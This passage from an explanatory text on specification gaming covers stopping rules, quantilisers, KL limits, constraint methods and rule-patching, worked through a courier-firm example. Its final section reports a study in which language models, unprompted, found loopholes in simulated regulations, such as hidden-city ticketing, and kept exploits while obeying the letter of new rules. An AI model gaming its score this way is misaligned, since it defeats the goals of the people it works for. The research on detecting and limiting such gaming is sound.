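In about a fifth of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, G rose and then fell. They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by a list of numbers that show how often it takes each action in each situation. The lists for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. M and G are weighted sums of the numbers in a list, so each increases fastest in one fixed direction. If the angle between these directions is less than 90°, a search that moves in M's direction also raises G. When the search reaches a face, it can only move along it in whatever direction still raises M, which may lower G.

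Suppose the courier firm can save up to 8 litres by reordering the stops and up to 20 litres by leaving parcels behind. M is the total saving. The managers count a litre saved by reordering as a gain of 1, but a litre saved by leaving parcels behind as a loss of 0.5. A search that follows M's direction raises both savings equally at first.

| Point on the path | Saved by reordering | Saved by leaving parcels | M | G |
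|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No better order left | 8 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| End | 8 | 20 | 28 | −2 |

M rises by 1.41 per unit of distance up to the middle row, but only by 1 after that. Karwowski and colleagues base their stopping rule on this slowdown. If φ is the largest plausible angle between the directions of M and G, the search should stop as soon as the gain in M per unit of distance falls below sin φ times its maximum. A step that passes this test makes an angle of less than 90° − φ with M's direction, and therefore less than 90° with G's, so it raises G.

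In the example, the angle is 71.6°, which gives a threshold of 1.34, and the search stops at the middle row. If the firm had believed the angle was at most 40°, the threshold would have been 0.91 and the search would have continued to the end.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in G, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the size and type of environment. This is because the rule stops the search as soon as the score on any plausible goal would start to fall. If the managers had valued each litre saved by leaving parcels behind at +0.5, stopping at the middle row would have given a G of 12 instead of 18.

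The angle φ is hard to estimate. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgements of G, if available. But if a courier firm asked its managers to judge only the dispatchers' plans, it would find no difference between M and G, because those plans never leave a parcel behind. It would then set φ to zero, and the rule would never stop the search.

The theory also fits evolution strategies poorly. M and G are weighted sums of action frequencies, but not of a neural network's weights. To apply the rule, a team would have to estimate how far each update changes the frequencies of all the texts a model might write, and sampling gives only a noisy estimate. If the team measured distance in the weights instead, the rule would stop the run at once. Almost all of an update to a large model is drift in directions that barely affect the score, so the gain per unit of distance would look tiny from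 the start.

The rule finds the best stopping point for the worst plausible goal only if the gain per unit of distance falls steadily, which may not happen when updates are noisy. According to Karwowski and colleagues, an unsteady fall is fairly harmless because it only makes the rule stop at a worse point. Underestimating φ is more serious because it can remove the protection altogether.

Maier and colleagues recommend stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it can't be optimised further. But a margin is hard to choose without knowing where G begins to fall. A held-out test is a more practical way to decide when to stop, as long as the team keeps another test for the final check. Stopping also gives up little improvement once the score has levelled off, as in the runs by Abdi and colleagues, where further training mostly increased forgetting.

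### Choosing a good candidate instead of the best

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction q of the candidates, in a paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015). Her example of the problem it addresses is a system that is meant to make money on the stock market but might accidentally crash it.

The guarantee is easy to derive. Let p(x) be the probability of candidate x in the base distribution, which is whatever produces candidates before selection. Removing all but the top fraction q makes each remaining candidate 1/q times as probable as before, so the quantiliser picks x with probability Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q. If c(x) is the harm that x would do, and is never negative, then

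Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(x)c(x)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of a random draw from the base distribution, and this bound doesn't require knowing what the harm is. Suppose 1 candidate in 10,000 is an exploit. With q = 1%, the quantiliser picks an exploit at most 1% of the time, however high its score. If exploits always get the top score, a search that takes the best of 10,000 candidates would pick an exploit 63% of the time.

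Taking the best of 100 candidates has the same guarantee, because it makes no candidate more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as it was before selection. If scores follow a bell curve, the quantiliser's choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, slightly higher than the 2.51 for the best of 100. No method with the same limit can achieve a higher average score, because the quantiliser gives the top-scoring candidates all the probability the limit allows.

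If the scorer has no exploits, this caution reduces the real improvement. In the earlier example where G and ξ were independent bell curves, the best of 1,000 candidates had an average G of 2.29. A quantiliser with q = 1% would average 1.88.

To turn the limit on harm into a guarantee about G, the team needs to know that the score never underrates a candidate. The discrepancy ξ can then be treated as the harm, and the average G is at least the average M minus 1/q times the base distribution's average ξ. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the theory to other kinds of error. If the score can underrate candidates by up to one point, the guarantee at q = 1% gets worse by 99 points, because underrated candidates can offset overrated ones in the base distribution's average ξ. If errors in both directions can be arbitrarily large, only a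 random draw from the base distribution has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers on a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The quantilisers were neural networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. On all three tasks, a reinforcement learner that maximised the proxy score exploited it, for example by trapping the pinball between two bumpers, and the quantilisers achieved a higher G. But only the strictest quantiliser on the hopping task, with q = 1%, clearly beat a network that imitated all the demonstrations. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than that network on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The experiment supports limiting the search, but it gives little evidence that selecting demonstrations by score was better than imitating all of them.

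Repeated selection quickly weakens the guarantee. Suppose a search keeps the top 20% of its candidates in each generation and fills the next generation with copies of them. An exploit can become up to five times as common in each generation, so after five generations it can be 5⁵, or 3,125, times as common. An exploit that started at 1 in 10,000 could then make up 31% of the population. After a sixth generation the factor is 15,625, so the guarantee no longer rules out a population made up entirely of exploits.

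Searches also mutate the survivors, and a mutated program may have had no chance of appearing in the original base distribution. Carey's restatement of Taylor's theory shows that no guarantee is possible for such candidates. A team can partly restore the guarantee by redefining the base distribution as what the same mutations would produce if the search chose parents at random. It could then run that process and count the exploits. But the factor still multiplies with every generation, so the guarantee is useful only for very short runs.

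The safest way to keep the guarantee is to draw all the candidates independently and select once. The loss in performance from giving up evolution depends on the task. In the experiments by Oved and colleagues, it was small on the scheduling task, once they had removed the exploits, and much larger on the two geometric tasks.

### Staying close to the starting point

Some black-box optimisers limit how far their cloud of candidates can move in one generation. Hüttenrauch and Neumann (2024), in *Robust Black-Box Optimization for Stochastic Search and Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, improve one such method, MORE. MORE fits a quadratic surrogate to recent scores, then chooses the cloud with the highest predicted average score among those whose KL divergence from the previous cloud is at most ε. Without this limit, the cloud would collapse onto the surrogate's best point, even if the surrogate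 was inaccurate.

They found that a single limit for the whole cloud didn't work well. Raising it mostly changed the cloud's shape instead of moving its centre faster, which made the search unstable, so they limited the centre and the shape separately. For a round cloud of fixed width σ, the divergence is the squared shift of the centre divided by 2σ², so a limit of ε lets the centre move by up to σ√(2ε).

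With σ = 5 and ε = 0.02, the van's speed could change by 1 km/h per generation. This limits how fast the search moves but not where it ends up. On the straight line, where slower driving always scored higher, the van would still slow from 80 to 20 km/h, but it would take 60 generations instead of about 15. A slower search does give people more time to notice the problem.

Limiting the total divergence from the starting cloud does restrict where the search can end up:

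| Limit on total KL | Slowest speed allowed (km/h) | G at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 46 |
| 8 | 60 | 48 |
| 32 | 40 | 40 |
| 72 | 20 | 16 |

The best limit is 8, but the firm could learn that only by measuring G. A limit of 2 would give it most of the improvement at much less risk.

A penalty for distance is a softer restriction. Suppose the firm subtracts λ times the squared change in speed from the score. The line gains 0.8 points for each km/h the van slows down, so the search would settle at 60 km/h with λ = 0.02 and at 40 km/h with λ = 0.01. Unlike a fixed limit, a penalty fails if an exploit gains enough points to outweigh it.

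A KL limit also protects less well against rare exploits than a quantiliser. A quantiliser with q = 1% has a KL divergence of 4.61 from its base distribution and picks a 1-in-10,000 exploit at most 1% of the time. Another search with the same divergence could pick that exploit 57% of the time. This is possible because KL divergence is an average over candidates, so a search can make one exploit much more likely and still stay within the limit. A quantiliser limits the increase in probability for each candidate separately.

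For language models, the team also has to decide whether to measure distance in the weights or in the outputs, because the two can be very different. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 50.1% and "no" 49.9%, a tiny change in its weights can reverse its answer. But swapping two units inside a layer, together with all their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing any output. Because large weight changes can have little effect on outputs, the evolution strategy in the experiments by Hoy and colleagues could move the weights much further than GRPO did without changing the outputs on Countdown any more than GRPO did.

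Since nearly all of the evolution strategy's movement was random drift, a penalty on the weights would mainly reduce that drift. For example, the team could move the weights 1% of the way back to the original model after every update. The squared length of the drift would then level off at about what 50 updates produce, however long the run lasted. Steady movement in one direction could still build up to 100 updates' worth. The penalty might therefore protect abilities that the score doesn't measure, if drift damages them. It would do much less against an exploit that raises the score steadily, because the movement towards that exploit isn't random.

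Comparing outputs is a more direct check on behaviour. The team can run each perturbed model and the original on the same prompts, and subtract a penalty from the score for the KL divergence between their outputs. This takes extra computation but needs no gradient. However, the penalty covers only the prompts compared. If Hoy and colleagues had measured the divergence only on mathematics problems, the penalty would have missed the change in the model's answers to yes-or-no questions.

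### Adding requirements

Another approach is to restrict which candidates can win. The next table applies four common methods to the courier firm's plans. Plans A and B deliver all 40 parcels, plan C leaves three behind and plan D delivers none.

| Method | Result | What the firm has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | ranks B, A, C, D | every parcel must arrive |
| Separate objectives | keeps B, C and D | deliveries matter, but not how much |
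| Lowest of several scores | ranks B, A, C, D | a plausible penalty for a missed parcel |
| Archive by parcels delivered | keeps B, C and D | deliveries might matter |

In 2000, Kalyanmoy Deb published three simple rules for handling hard constraints in an evolutionary search. A candidate that meets the constraints beats one that doesn't. If both meet them, the higher score wins. If neither does, the smaller violation wins. The user doesn't have to choose a penalty for violations, and the search still gets some guidance when all the starting candidates are invalid. However, the rules can block progress if the only way to a much better candidate is through invalid ones.

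When an evolution strategy averages its candidates, the team has to test the updated model as well as the candidates. The update is a weighted combination of many noise vectors, so the resulting model can violate a constraint even if every candidate in the generation met it.

Keeping objectives separate avoids having to decide in advance how many litres of fuel a parcel is worth. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Plan B dominates plan A because both deliver every parcel and B uses less fuel. Plan C uses even less fuel than B but delivers three fewer parcels, so neither dominates the other. The search keeps both so that the manager can see this trade-off.

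This works less well as the number of objectives grows. If two candidates have independent random scores on each objective, the chance that one dominates the other is 50% with two objectives but only 0.2% with ten. Dominance would then give the search little basis for choosing between candidates. The search can still ignore any objective that nobody included.

The search can use the lowest of several scores for each candidate. If one of the scorers gives the true G, the lowest score can't be higher than G, so a candidate whose lowest score is high must be good. This guarantee doesn't apply if the scorers share a blind spot, as ensembles often do. The scores also have to use the same units, and an overly harsh scorer can make the search reject almost every improvement.

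Karwowski and colleagues extend this idea to every goal whose direction is within φ of M's. They split a policy's list of action frequencies into one part along M's direction and another at right angles to it. The worst-case score is proportional to the length of the first part minus tan φ times the length of the second. At 71.6°, each unit at right angles cancels three units in M's direction. Maximising this score finds the policy, out of all possible policies, that does best under the worst plausible goal, whereas the stopping rule considers only policies along one search path. It still requires a reliable upper limit on φ.

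Diversity-seeking methods such as MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keep an archive with one cell for each kind of candidate. If the firm spread 8,000 candidates evenly over the 41 possible numbers of delivered parcels, about 195 would fall in each cell. The best plan that delivers everything would then be selected from about 195 candidates instead of 8,000, so the selection pressure would be much weaker.

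The lower pressure reduces the chance of an exploit in any one cell. If 1 in 1,000 candidates in a cell is an exploit with the top score, an exploit would win that cell 18% of the time. But the search as a whole may find as many exploits as before, and it keeps the highest-scoring candidate in every cell. The archive helps mainly by letting people compare cells. If the score rises steadily as the number of delivered parcels falls, the scorer is probably missing something. An archive that divided plans by van colour wouldn't show this.

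### Patching exploits as they appear

A team that doesn't know every requirement in advance can start with an incomplete scorer and add a rule whenever the search finds an exploit. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, used SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, to test how well this works. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 are synthetic systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 are versions of those synthetic systems set in fictional worlds.

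A language model reads the rules and the scoring system, then proposes a strategy in words. A second language model simulates the consequences and returns a score. After each round, the system turns every successful exploit into a new rule and adds it to the next prompt. No prompt includes an instruction to look for loopholes.

In a simulation of airline tickets, the score rewarded travellers for arriving cheaply. One strategy included hidden-city ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection. It included advice to take only hand luggage, because checked bags would continue to the final destination. This strategy used loopholes covered by nine of the ten known amendments.

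Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that left the model's weights unchanged. Evolutionary prompting used a language model to combine and mutate strategies, while iterative prompting only added the new rules to the prompt. Best-of-n used the whole budget on a single round of samples, without new rules. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

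| Method | Real regulations | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61 | 52 | 52 |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53 | 52 | 59 |
| Best-of-n | 54 | 44 | 61 |
| Iterative prompting | 43 | 46 | 51 |

Liu and colleagues found that, over all 72 systems, reinforcement learning found 56% of the loopholes and evolutionary prompting found 55%, so the results don't suggest that a population search is much safer. They emphasise reinforcement learning's lead on the real regulations, and its loopholes did survive longer as new rules accumulated. Judges also rated the evolutionary strategies for the real regulations as less feasible, at 1.9 out of 4 compared with 2.8 for reinforcement learning.

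These figures depend on language models, which simulated the consequences and decided whether a strategy matched a known loophole. In a check of 100 matching decisions, the judging model agreed with the final human verdict on 93. The percentages measure how many known loopholes a method found, not how much damage the strategies would do in the real world.

Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. Higher penalties delayed the reinforcement learner's first successful loophole, but even at 20 times the original level, the model found most of the loopholes. This is probably because a good loophole avoids the penalised outcomes. If the courier firm's score penalised late parcels, a plan might avoid the penalty by never loading the parcels that would be late.

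Liu and colleagues also tried limiting the training itself, using three of the real regulations. Without any limit, the model found 70% of the known loopholes on average. With penalties on KL divergence from the original model, it found between 67% and 73%, with no clear trend as the penalty grew. Making the model's sampling less random had the largest effect, reducing the share found to 57%. If each regulation had ten known loopholes, that drop is four loopholes out of 30, which could be partly chance. They applied these limits only to the reinforcement learner, so the effect of similar limits on evolutionary search is unknown.

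They then extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five of the real regulations. The model found 12 to 65 different loopholes in each, and the system added 12 to 58 new rules. The highest scores mostly came early, but later strategies often kept the same exploit while following the wording of the new rules. In four of the five cases, no strategy passed in the final round. The rules may have finally closed the loopholes, or they may have become so broad that they also blocked honest strategies.

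Many of the new rules blocked one version of an exploit without changing why it raised the score. The courier firm could make the same mistake after finding plan C by adding a rule that protects only the three remote farms as a group. That rule would block just one of the 9,880 ways to leave three parcels behind, while requiring every parcel to arrive would block all of them.
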